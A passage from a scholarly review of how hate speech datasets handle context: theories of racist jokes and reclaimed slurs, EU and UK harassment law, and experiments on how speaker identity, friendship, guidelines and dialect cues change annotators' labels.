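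The argument is strongest for message D. Cercas Curry and colleagues stress that annotators overlook stereotypes that sound kind, such as the claim that women need to be protected. The stranger's remark to the wheelchair user is similar, since it assumes that going shopping is a feat for a disabled person. It makes that assumption even if the stranger meant well and the recipient was pleased. Message A is just as clear, because the joke is about a stereotype.

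If the friends in message C use ethnic stereotypes, their chat is hateful too, however much they enjoy it. Many people will find that hard to accept. Cercas Curry and colleagues can answer that a platform could label the chat hateful and still leave it up, because on their view whether a statement is hateful doesn't depend on whether a particular forum should allow it. This is consistent, but it only helps if whoever uses the labels decides separately what to remove, which a filter trained to remove everything marked "hate" would not do.

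Message B is harder for them. The greeting makes no claim about gay men, so the slur itself is the only possible evidence of a stereotype. The word expresses contempt by the conventions of the wider society, but not within the two friends' circle. Cercas Curry and colleagues tie meaning to "the cultural and temporal context" of a statement, and these men belong to both cultures. The rule needs a way to choose between those cultures, and the obvious way is to ask who is speaking to whom.

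The question about stereotypes can also misclassify simpler posts. Someone who complains about a stereotype refers to it, so an annotator who applied the question literally would mark the complaint as hateful. A threat to kill the members of a group might not refer to any stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues quote the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks, so they presumably want such a threat to count as hate speech. A guideline would need a second question to cover threats and an exception for people who quote or criticise stereotypes.

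Dataset makers also need a way to establish the cultural fact. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that a minority of annotators with the relevant experience may be right when the majority is wrong, but that belonging to the target group is not necessarily enough. They concede that the borders are fuzzy and that communities have to keep negotiating them. Dataset makers therefore still have to decide whose judgment to rely on.

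### When a joke about race is racist

A joke can mention a stereotype to repeat it or to make fun of it, and the presence of the stereotype doesn't show which. Merrie Bergmann argues that humour is sexist if people must hold sexist beliefs to see what is incongruous in it, or if those beliefs add to the fun. Anderson, who extends this account to race, replies that people need only know the stereotype to see the incongruity, and that they may laugh at the delivery. If Anderson is right, an annotator's own laughter isn't evidence of whether a joke is sexist.

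Anderson proposes three categories instead of two for humour that relies on racial stereotypes:

- It is merely racial if the speaker aims to subvert the stereotype and can reasonably expect the audience to recognise this.
- It is racially insensitive if the speaker has no such aim, or has it but can't expect the audience to see it.
- It is racist if it wrongly harms someone because of their race, or if malice or disregard motivates the speaker.

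The middle category is for people like the South Korean newcomer, whose jokes are neither innocent nor malicious. If the scale covered sex as well as race, message A would belong there too, as long as the man only wanted a laugh. If he told the joke because he thinks little of women, it would belong in the worst category. Annotators would still argue about his attitude, but the answer would matter less because the joke would not count as innocent either way.

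The scale is so strict that a silly joke with no political point counts as insensitive merely because it doesn't subvert anything. Anderson defends this strictness when stereotypes about a group are so ingrained that repeating them does damage, but leaves open whether it is justified for jokes about dominant groups.

All three categories depend on the occasion. *Why so serious* (Anderson, 2023) argues that people who think it matters who tells a joke should judge each telling rather than the text. Annotators who have only the text can record that a joke uses a stereotype, but they usually can't place the telling on Anderson's scale. A guideline that adopted the scale would have to give annotators information about the speaker and the audience.

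### Why a group member can use the slur

Claudia Bianchi's account of reclaimed slurs also depends on an audience that can recognise the speaker's attitude. Jusińska's *Slur Reclamation* (2021) compares it with a rival account by Robin Jeshion.

In Bianchi's example, a gay man called Al tells his gay friend Bob that a new colleague is surely gay, and uses a slur to say so. Al means that the colleague is gay, but he uses the slur to echo people who despise gay men, and makes it clear that he rejects their view. The word keeps its contemptuous meaning, and Al is ridiculing that meaning. This works only if listeners can tell what he is doing, and his being gay is strong evidence. A straight man might feel the same way as Al, but anyone who overheard him use the slur could take him for a bigot.

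Jeshion thinks the word itself changes meaning. Some speakers use it in a new way, others copy them, and eventually the new use becomes a convention, often alongside the old one. In what Jeshion calls pride reclamation, members of the group present the word in public as a fitting name for themselves, as they did with "queer". Outsiders may then use it too. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and outsiders generally may not use it. Jusińska argues that the accounts are compatible, because ironic echoes of the kind Bianchi describes are part of how a word acquires its new meaning.

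Anderson and Ernie Lepore treat slurs as prohibited words, even inside quotation marks, but hold that membership of the target group gives a speaker "a defeasible escape clause". The phrase comes from Zeman (2025), *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, which also reports Anderson's later observation that in some African American communities the n-word can simply mean "friend" or "man", without any pride or irony.

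All these accounts allow message B to be innocent, but each suggests a different guideline. Jeshion's would need a regularly updated list of words, showing how far each has been reclaimed and who may use it. Under Bianchi's, annotators would look for signs of mockery that the audience could have noticed. Under Anderson and Lepore's, they would mainly need to establish the speaker's group. The first two guidelines may not work for the n-word used to mean "friend", since annotators who look for pride or irony would find neither.

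The accounts give different results for Message C. Neither friend belongs to the group he or she insults, so Jeshion's insular reclamation does not cover them and the escape clause does not apply. But Bianchi allows some outsiders to echo a slur under highly controlled conditions. A private chat between friends who know each other's views might qualify, if they really are mocking bigots.

Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro think even such a chat does some moral harm. In a scenario that Zeman discusses, progressive friends imitate bigots for fun and nobody misunderstands them. But as they repeat the slur, it stops feeling forbidden, and they become more likely to use it among people who will take it at face value. Zeman notes a possible objection: if so, no setting is really controlled. Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro want speakers to weigh that harm, and do not propose a general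 ban. Their argument may give the friends a reason to stop, but it is a much weaker reason to label the chat hate speech, because an annotator has to judge the messages as sent, and these don't show the friends' future habits.

### Resistance and hostility inside the group

Díaz and colleagues argue that in-group insults can do good. Drag queens insult each other partly to toughen themselves against abuse from outsiders. Díaz and colleagues compare them with the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who used insults to attack social convention and trained themselves for hardship. On this view, a filter that deletes the insults takes away a means of defence. Similarly, *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) describes appropriating a slur as a way to disrupt the unfair hierarchies that slurs reinforce.

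Díaz and colleagues are more cautious about what a platform should allow. They say that "verifiable absence of harm" would be enough to permit offensive language, but hardly anyone could verify that on a public platform. Also, not every member of a group regards reclamation as resistance. Zeman reports that some African Americans have opposed the appropriation of the n-word from the beginning, and that critics of such projects think the projects can strengthen the prejudice they are meant to fight.

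Kotajärvi argues, by contrast, that members of a group can produce hate speech against it. The thesis examines 10,593 comments from 4chan's LGBT board, collected by hand from 2015–16 and 2023–24. Much of the hostility targets trans women who don't pass, meaning that others can tell they are trans. Some posters insist that such women are really men, and one tells another user to commit suicide. Kotajärvi suggests that some posters hope to make trans people look better to outsiders by disowning those they find embarrassing.

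A familiar slur for trans people was a poor indicator of this hostility. Posters often used it warmly, and when it was hostile on its own, they aimed it at themselves. The worst attacks used the board's own jargon, which rose from about 17% of all terms for trans people in the earlier comments to about 40% in the later ones. That rise is only weak evidence of growing hostility, because a few of the jargon terms are harmless.

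The bigger weakness is that the board is anonymous. Kotajärvi infers from the topics, the board's nickname and the way people write about themselves that most posters are trans, but can't confirm it for any particular comment, so some of the abuse may come from outsiders. Still, one poster apologises for being transphobic while describing their own struggle to pass, and it would be unreasonable to attribute all such comments to impostors.

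Kotajärvi defines in-group hate speech by three features: hostile words, hostile intent and an audience that accepts it. Message B has the hostile words and the accepting audience but not the hostile intent, so a rule based on the words alone or on the recipient's reaction can't distinguish it from in-group hate speech. This is a strong argument for keeping intent in a guideline, however hard it is to judge.

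However, the audience's acceptance is doubtful, because users responded angrily to the call for suicide. Kotajärvi replies that people who keep visiting the board expect such posts, and compares them to victims of domestic violence who stay with a violent partner. But people can expect abuse without accepting it, as such victims show. A guideline should treat membership of the target group as evidence of what the speaker meant, but membership alone should never decide the label.

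### A legal test that combines purpose and effect

Under European law, either the intent or the effect of conduct can make it harassment. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of violating someone's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. A second directive from the same year defines it similarly for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Section 26 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 also uses "purpose or effect" but requires only violated dignity or a hostile environment, not both.

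Under section 26, it is enough that the speaker had the forbidden purpose. If the complaint rests on effect, a tribunal must consider how the complainant perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. A complaint based on extreme offence at a trivial remark will therefore fail, but good intentions are no defence for a speaker who caused serious humiliation.

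The Act applies in settings such as workplaces and schools, but not in private chats between friends. The outcomes below show how the test would apply if all four messages were sent or spoken at work. They are interpretations of the Act's wording.

- **Message A:** A woman who reads the joke on a staff forum could complain, though the man probably had no forbidden purpose. A single mild joke about driving is unlikely to be enough. A long run of them might be.
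- **Message B:** The greeting doesn't harass the friend, because he welcomes it. A colleague who overhears it could complain on his own behalf, but the tribunal would consider that two gay men were greeting each other.
- **Message C:** The insults harass neither friend as long as both welcome them. If one later says that he was only playing along, the tribunal would have to weigh his account against how the exchange looked at the time. A colleague from either ethnic group who overheard the insults would probably have a better case than the one in message B.
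- **Message D:** The remark is related to disability but has no bad purpose. If the wheelchair user is pleased, it isn't harassment. If she feels humiliated, the question is whether that effect is reasonable. One clumsy compliment would probably fall short, while a colleague who repeated it every week could be in trouble.

An annotator could apply the reasonableness check, but without a hearing. A tribunal can question both sides about their relationship and the reaction. An annotator with only the text has to imagine a reasonable recipient, which is nearly the same as Philips's test.

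Harassment law also protects particular people from unwanted conduct, so it does not cover hatred that everyone present welcomes. If two antisemites exchange messages about Jews, neither harasses the other, and no Jewish person has seen the messages. A hate speech guideline that copied section 26 word for word would not count their messages as hate speech.

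## How jokes and slurs are received: experiments and recipients' own judgments

Philips's test for racist jokes depends on what harm one can reasonably expect, and Bianchi's account of reclaimed slurs works only if listeners can tell that a speaker is mocking bigots. Psychologists have tested how people react to such speech, usually by varying one detail of a short scene, such as the speaker's race, and comparing participants' ratings. Like annotators, the participants judge an exchange between people they don't know, but they have been given the varied detail, which annotators often lack.

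### One joke, different tellers

People tend to take criticism of a group better from a member than from an outsider, a pattern known as the intergroup sensitivity effect. *It's Only Funny If We Say It* (Thai, Borgella and Sanchez, 2019) examines whether the same is true of disparagement humour, meaning jokes that belittle a person or group.

In the first study, a gay or straight person told either a joke at gay people's expense or a joke that disparaged nobody. The University of Queensland's *It's only funny... if we say it* (2019) reports that participants received the anti-gay joke better when the teller was gay. The second study used a mock Facebook profile of an Asian, Black or white man who had posted a joke about Asian people. Participants found the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man was Asian, Thai and Borgella report in The Conversation's *Was that joke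 funny or offensive*. The comparison with the Black profile suggests that the joker has to belong to the group being joked about, not just to any minority.

In the third study, Thai and colleagues asked participants how acceptable it is for members of various groups to joke about their own group or another. They were consistently more receptive to jokes about gender, race and sexual orientation when the joker belonged to the target group.

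Annotators would therefore probably judge message A, the joke about women drivers, less harshly if a woman had posted it. This doesn't show that the milder judgment is right. Participants who make allowances for a group member might do the same for users of 4chan's LGBT board who tell other trans people that they are really men. The ratings also come from people reading a joke in an experiment, and a joke they call acceptable could still hurt someone it is about.

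### Slurs between friends and strangers

Thai and colleagues varied whether the speaker belonged to the target group, while Conor O'Dea and colleagues varied whether the speaker and the target were friends, the other sense of "in-group". In two studies from 2015, White participants read about a White person using the n-word, or its variant ending in -a, toward a Black person. Participants rated both forms as less offensive between friends than between strangers, and the variant as less offensive than the standard form. The second study replicated these results and linked the ratings to participants' tendencies to justify or suppress prejudice.

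This is the closest laboratory test of message C, the ethnic insults between friends, because the speaker doesn't belong to the group the slur refers to. Raters still found the slur less offensive when the two people were friends. But all the raters were White, like the speaker, so their ratings can't show how the Black friend felt or how a Black stranger would have felt on overhearing it.

O'Dea and colleagues reversed the roles in *Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals* (2020). In the first study, as ZME Science (2020) describes it, 324 White participants read a brief story in which a Black person referred to a White person during a basketball game. The researchers varied whether the two were friends or strangers and which term the Black person used: one of the two forms of the n-word, a slur for White people, an ordinary insult or the neutral "buddy".

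PsyPost (2020) reports that participants judged both forms of the n-word to be less derogatory and more friendly than either the slur for White people or the ordinary insult. They again found slurs between friends less offensive than slurs between strangers. A second study with 211 Black participants gave similar results for the variant ending in -a.

The White person in this story is called a word that doesn't describe White people, which may be why it wasn't hurtful. The result therefore isn't evidence of how people react when an outsider calls someone by a slur for that person's own group. It does show that people can hear a slur as friendly even when the speaker and recipient belong to different groups, so an exemption that covers only speech between two members of the target group would be narrower than ordinary usage.

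### Taking a slur for oneself

A third kind of experiment concerns people who apply a slur to themselves. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013), by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reports ten of these. Their idea is that people who label themselves "capture" the word and deny it to others, as the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* puts it.

In experiments by Galinsky and colleagues, participants were more willing to call themselves by a derogatory name for their group when the group had power, but having power as individuals made no such difference. Participants felt more powerful after labelling themselves this way. Observers also saw self-labellers and their group as more powerful, and then judged the label less negatively. These effects appeared for derogatory words such as "queer", but not for plain descriptions such as "woman" or for majority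 labels such as "straight".

These results fit Jeshion's view that a slur can stop expressing contempt as members of the group use it in a new way. They are weaker evidence about message B, where a gay man applies the word to a friend, because someone who labels himself has consented to the word and the friend may not have.

If seeing people use a slur for themselves makes observers think better of the word, annotators who read many reclaimed uses in a batch could become too lenient toward the hostile posts in it. This is a guess, since the experiments did not study annotation, but a dataset maker could easily check it by shuffling the order of the posts.

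### What people infer from intent and harm

In all these scenes, participants had to infer what the speaker meant. *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination* (Swim, Scott and colleagues, 2003) instead reports four experiments that varied the intent and the harm. Participants were more likely to judge an actor prejudiced and the behaviour discriminatory when the actor intended to discriminate.

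When the intent was uncertain, participants were more inclined to see the behaviour as discriminatory if the target suffered more, and that judgment then affected what they thought of the actor. They were still more cautious about condemning the person than the act.

Many annotators face this uncertainty. If a guideline tells them to judge by intent but the post doesn't reveal it, they are likely to judge by the harm they imagine and then attribute a matching intent. Their label would appear to describe the speaker's intent but would actually be based on a guess about the effect on the recipient. The caution about condemning people also suggests that the wording of the question matters. For message D, the kind remark that demeans a wheelchair user, more annotators would probably answer yes to "Is this remark discriminatory?" than to "Is this speaker prejudiced?"

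People's predictions of how recipients will react have their own bias. In *The influence of target group status*, Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014) first looked at real groups and found that insults seemed more offensive when people thought the target group had lower social status. In a second study, they varied status experimentally, and people again found slurs against a low-status group especially offensive. People's expectation that members of the low-status group would react more emotionally statistically explained this effect.

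This expectation could be wrong if, as Díaz and colleagues suggested, frequent disrespect makes people more tolerant of it. An annotator who predicts great distress from a low-status group would then overestimate the visible reaction, though the label could still be right for other reasons. Henry and colleagues measured observers' expectations, and only the recipients could say whether those were correct.

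### What a joke does to its audience

Philips thought that a joke could be racist because it promotes an atmosphere in which people mistreat a group. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed a mechanism by which that might happen, called prejudiced norm theory:

1. A joke invites listeners to stop thinking critically about its subject.
2. Listeners who accept the invitation come to see the situation as one where people may make light of discrimination.
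3. Prejudiced listeners are the most likely to accept it.
4. They then feel free to express or act on prejudice that they normally hold back.

On this theory, people who are already prejudiced take the joke as a sign that nobody present will object, but the joke does not make anyone prejudiced. It can harm members of the target group even if they never hear it, so the laughing replies to message A could be part of the harm.

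The best-known test is *More than "just a joke"* (2008), by Ford and colleagues, whose participants had completed a measure of hostile sexism (open antagonism toward women). In the first experiment, hostile sexism predicted how much money participants would give to a women's organisation after they read sexist jokes, but not after they read neutral jokes or sexist statements without humour. In the second, participants watched comedy sketches and then cut the budgets of five student organisations. Hostile sexism predicted how much they cut from the women's organisation, compared with the other four, only if the sketches were sexist. Participants' belief that others present would approve of the cuts accounted for this link.

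The comparison with serious statements is a problem for any guideline that treats humour as an excuse. If Ford and colleagues are right, a sexist joke can have an effect that the same opinion stated seriously does not, because listeners are wary of the serious statement. In a separate summary for The Conversation, Ford adds that men high in hostile sexism were more tolerant of workplace harassment after reading sexist jokes than after reading neutral ones.

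The effect also seems to depend on the target. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford, 2019) compared jokes about gay men with jokes about politicians. Participants considered prejudice against politicians completely acceptable, and jokes about politicians didn't change that. Social norms about prejudice against gay men were less settled, and participants found this prejudice more acceptable after reading jokes about gay men than after reading serious disparaging comments or none. The jokes also made prejudice more acceptable against groups in a similar position that the jokes didn't mention. If this last result is sound, asking the recipient or even the whole target group would miss some of the people affected.

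### Failed replications

In a study of 107 people, Thomae and Viki (2013) reported that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more willing to say they would act like the man in a series of date-rape scenarios. *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) repeated the study with 530 men and found no such effect.

Each man in their two replications read five jokes. Four of the jokes were sexist in one group and only one in the other. One sexist joke said that women have small feet so that they can stand close to the sink. The men then read the scenarios and said whether they would have behaved the same way. The researchers preregistered both studies, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before recruiting anyone.

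If sexist jokes have a worse effect on men who are more hostile to women, the interaction between hostile sexism and joke type should be positive. It was 0.09 in the original study, but −0.12 in the first replication and −0.04 in the second. When McLatchie and Thomae combined all three studies, they obtained a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning the data were about 25 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was the kind of effect they had modelled.

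The replications also have weaknesses. They included no attention checks, and some participants who had the option to add a joke pasted in irrelevant text instead. Excluding them did not change the main conclusion. The men also rated the supposedly neutral jokes as fairly sexist. In the second replication, these jokes averaged 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the sexist jokes, so the two groups' experiences may have been too similar to produce much difference.

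McLatchie and Thomae don't think they have refuted prejudiced norm theory as a whole, and they are right, since their studies didn't ask anyone to donate money or cut a budget. But they do show that the original evidence was weak, which is a reason for caution about related results that nobody has repeated in the same way. For example, they cite a finding by Romero-Sánchez and colleagues (2017) that sexist jokes had a worse effect on men when a woman told them. That experiment is worth repeating because the result, if it holds, would be a problem for guidelines that excuse members of the target group. The tellers whom audiences forgive most readily would be doing more damage.

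A newer experiment also gave a mostly negative result. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people a clip of about 80 seconds by the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. Half saw sexist material, including a rape joke, and half saw jokes on other subjects that a pilot group had found equally offensive. The sexist clip made no difference to benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. Weber and colleagues didn't measure hostile sexism, the main focus of Ford's work, and they caution that their result is not strong evidence either way.

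The sexist clip may have had a small effect on the women in the audience. After watching it, women were less interested than men in leading a group task (d = 0.37, about a third of a standard deviation). There was no clear gap after the other clip. The direct comparison between women who saw the two clips just missed statistical significance (d = 0.31, p = 0.052), so the result is suggestive at best. These women were bystanders in the relevant sense, because the jokes were about their group but not addressed to them. If the effect is real, asking them "Were you offended?" might have missed it completely.

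Weber and colleagues also found that the funnier people thought a clip was, the less sexist (r = −0.30) and the less inappropriate (r = −0.62) they judged it to be. Amusement may make people overlook sexism, or noticing sexism may stop them from being amused. Either way, an annotator's answer to "Is this joke sexist?" probably depends partly on their sense of humour. Dataset makers could measure how much by also asking whether the joke was funny.

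### Asking the people involved

None of these experiments asked people about messages they had actually received. The cyberbullying study that Bhandari cites comes closer. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) used posts from TalkLife, an online support forum where most users are between 15 and 24. Users choose a category for each post they write. The researchers took 1,200 posts that users had filed under "Bullying" and 800 filed under mental health, family, friends or relationships, leaving out any that contained the word "bully". Five students then sorted the same 2,000 posts into the same five categories.

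The students labeled only 535 posts as bullying, fewer than half as many as the authors did. Their agreement was moderate at first (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) and rose to 0.79 after a two-hour discussion of the disputed posts. The rulebook they wrote in that discussion required the label "not bullying" for any post they were unsure about. The students became much more consistent with each other, but their labels remained far from the authors', which illustrates James's point that agreement doesn't show that labels are right.

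The students tended to miss posts that described the pain but not the incident. One author angrily insisted that a short skirt is not an invitation to touch anyone. The post reads as general advice, but the author had filed it under bullying, presumably because of something that had happened.

Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. A simple classifier trained on the authors' labels found 72% of the posts that authors had filed under bullying, while one trained on the students' labels found 29%. The second model was more often right when it flagged a post (80% of the time, compared with 61% for the first). But Kim and colleagues scored both models against the authors' categories, which gave the model trained on authors' labels an advantage.

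The gap between 1,200 and 535 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Each person could choose only one category, and a post about a cruel boyfriend fits both "Bullying" and "Relationships". A student who chose "Relationships" may still have recognized the cruelty.

A bigger limitation is that the forum users were classifying their own accounts of what had happened to them, and nobody labelled the messages or acts that had hurt them. People also post on a support forum because something is wrong, so someone who laughed at a friend's insult would have no reason to write about it. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders miss hurt when the victim describes it indirectly. It can't show how often outsiders see hurt where there was none, which is the mistake that matters for messages B and C.

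Kim and colleagues suggest that outsiders' labels might suit online games for teenagers, where rude language is normal and a platform may want to catch only serious cases, but this doesn't follow from their data. Their students were cautious about calling a stranger's story bullying. The same students might well have labelled far too much as bullying if they had been shown a stream of insults between teammates.

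Even when asked directly, recipients may understate how much something hurt them. Kim and colleagues cite research in which victims rarely reported bullying to platforms or authorities. They also cite a 2015 study by Gualdo and colleagues in which victims often said that cyberbullying had affected them less than bullies expected, unless the victims were also bullied offline. The bullies may have overestimated their impact, or the victims may not have wanted to admit being hurt, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

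A direct test would ask the people who received real messages how they felt, then compare their answers with annotators' labels. The Discord messages that Fillies and colleagues collected would have suited this test, but only five outside annotators labelled them. Thirty users wrote 90% of the messages in that chat room, so the regulars must have known each other's habits fairly well. One user wrote 2,488 of the hateful messages, about 44% of them. We can't tell from the text whether the other regulars took that person's insults as a running joke, in which case they would dispute thousands of the labels, or were sick of them, in which case the labels are right.

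### Toxic words between people who follow each other

Platforms rarely have the recipient's opinion, but they do have records of who follows whom. Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020), in *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, used these records as a proxy for friendship. From January to March 2019, they collected about 178,000 Twitter replies containing at least one of 56 words, which ranged from racial slurs to mild vulgarities such as "poop". They looked up the relationship between speaker and recipient immediately, before it could change.

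Three student annotators then labelled 6,774 of the replies. A reply counted as toxic if it directed harassing, threatening or offensive language at a particular person or group. Two annotators read each reply and agreed 85% of the time, and the third settled disagreements.

| Relationship | Replies labelled | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows the other | 2,179 | 28% |
| Only the recipient follows the speaker | 1,469 | 58% |
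| Only the speaker follows the recipient | 1,610 | 61% |
| Neither follows the other | 1,516 | 75% |

The same words were a much stronger sign of toxicity between strangers than between friends. "Stupid", for example, strongly predicted a toxic label when neither user followed the other, but hardly at all when both did. Adding the relationship to a classifier's input raised its F1 score by four to five points. Every reply in the table contained a word from the list, so the table's figures don't measure how often friends or strangers are abusive in general.

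An annotator can't assume that replies between mutual followers are harmless, though. More than a quarter of them were toxic, and mutual followers wrote more of the collected replies than any other group. If the labelled replies are typical, mutual followers wrote about a quarter of the toxic replies that Radfar and colleagues collected. Mutual following is also a rough measure of friendship, since colleagues and rivals follow each other too.

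The annotators could look up additional context, so they may have noticed that two users were friendly and assumed that friends don't mean their insults. If so, the low figure for mutual followers partly reflects that assumption. Deletions provide a check that doesn't depend on the annotators. Two weeks after posting, 9.6% of the replies between mutual followers had disappeared, compared with 15% of those between unconnected users. This difference is consistent with the annotators' labels, though people delete tweets for many reasons.

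Radfar and colleagues didn't ask recipients how they took the replies. They also acknowledge that a reply is occasionally toxic toward someone other than its recipient, and that such cases are hard to detect. One example would be two straight friends trading an anti-gay slur in public. If the two follow each other, that is some evidence that neither minds the slur, but it doesn't show whether a gay user reading the thread would mind.

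## Experiments that change the instructions or the context

Radfar and colleagues' annotators could look up who was talking to whom, which may have led them to judge exchanges between friends more leniently. Researchers can't check this from a single set of labels. They need to give annotators the same texts under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the guideline, the wording of the question or how much of the conversation annotators see.

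### A definition, a short rule and a full guideline

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) ran the simplest experiment of this kind in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They gave 56 people the same 20 German tweets about refugees. They showed 25 of these people, chosen at random, Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet. The rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race or religion. The other 31 people relied on their own idea of hate speech.

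| Answer | With Twitter's rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Twitter should ban the tweet | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Offensiveness, from 1 to 6 (mean) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The two groups differed statistically significantly only on whether tweets should be banned (p = 0.01). Participants who weren't shown the definition called many tweets hateful that they wouldn't ban, while those who were shown it gave the same answer to both questions 96% of the time. Ross and colleagues think the participants who saw the definition partly aligned their opinions with it. A simpler explanation is that the definition was a list of what Twitter bans, so anyone who thought a tweet fitted it had already answered the question about banning.

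The rule didn't reliably improve agreement. Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups and all three questions. The researchers themselves, who knew the published definitions, had reached an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets. They give the example of a claim that refugees will live off "our" money. It is clearly a generalisation, but a rule against "directly attacking" people doesn't settle whether it is hate speech.

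Röttger and colleagues had much more success with a longer text. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
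| Short rule | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition: abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guideline | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed criteria, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The one-sentence definition did not improve agreement. The annotators who had it also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, so they were probably still giving their own opinions. This fits the result from Ross and colleagues, and it is a problem for the many datasets whose annotators got little more than a definition.

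The jump to 0.78 shows that a detailed guideline can get 20 strangers to apply one rule. As James warned about agreement in general, it doesn't show that the rule is good. Röttger and colleagues report no comparison with any outside standard and present the experiment only to illustrate the two kinds of annotation.

One can also calculate from the two agreement figures how often each group gave its less common answer, because the agreement expected by chance depends only on that share. It was about 20% of the labels in the first two groups and 17% in the third. If the less common answer was "hateful" in all three groups, the guideline hardly changed how many "hateful" labels annotators gave and mainly increased their agreement on which posts were hateful.

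Two features of the design probably made the gain larger than it would be in a typical project. The researchers picked only tweets on which the original three annotators had split two to one, which left a lot of disagreement to remove. Only the third group was told to ignore personal feelings, so the criteria may not account for all of the gain.

In a smaller study of 400 tweets from the same dataset, Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, also found that structured criteria reduce variation. Two annotators who were asked only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, while two others who used a scoring scheme reached 0.75. But the first pair were a marketing student and a linguistics student, and the second pair were both linguistics students trained in the scheme. With two people in each condition, the second pair's similar backgrounds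 could account for much of the difference.

Hou's scheme is easier to apply than to defend. Annotators decide whether the language is explicitly directed at someone else, then score its aggression, adding one point for a slur or vulgar word and half a point for an intensifier such as a rhetorical question. A tweet is toxic if it is both directed and aggressive. Under this rule, a tweet in which someone swears at their own bad luck is correctly labelled non-toxic. But message B, the gay man's greeting, addresses a friend and contains a slur, so an annotator who applied the scheme literally would mark it as toxic. Message A, the joke about women drivers, might be marked non-toxic, because remarks that only imply their target, as ironic ones often do, count as undirected.

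The layout of the task can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a labelling form and found considerable differences in how much content they labelled hateful or offensive. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions.

### Telling annotators about the speaker

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when annotators learn something about who wrote a tweet. They focused on African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are harmless. They first took two existing datasets, one by Davidson and colleagues and one of about 100,000 tweets by Founta and colleagues. Using software, they estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect. Tweets more likely to be in the dialect were more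 often labelled "offensive" in the first dataset (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

In the second dataset, much of the correlation with the "hateful" category came from one word, the variant of the n-word that ends in -a. The correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing it. The correlation with "abusive" didn't depend on that word.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted how often it wrongly flagged tweets that annotators had passed as harmless.

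| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These are errors by the annotators' own standard, so they add to any undue harshness toward the dialect in the labels themselves. In other collections of tweets, the classifiers flagged dialect tweets as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as White-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data also flagged tweets by self-identified African American users 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. These wider comparisons are evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state.

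To see whether better information would help, the researchers had crowd workers label 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the likely race of its author, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. All the workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives their answers for tweets in African American English.

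| Question | Condition | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | Tweet only | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| | Dialect shown | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| | Likely race shown | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| Offensive to anyone? | Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| | Dialect shown | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| | Likely race shown | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Both cues significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the race cue significantly lowered ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

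Besides the cue, the second and third groups got added instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The instructions gave the n-word variant as an example and included a worked example in which a Black author's use of it was not toxic. These workers therefore had both a rule about in-group speech and the facts they needed to apply it. A dataset maker who copied only the race label might see a smaller effect.

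About three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. It might have led workers to excuse some dialect tweets that were abusive, such as sexist insults. The researchers couldn't check for this because they had no independent measure of which tweets deserved the label. They also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the bias in the first part would disappear.

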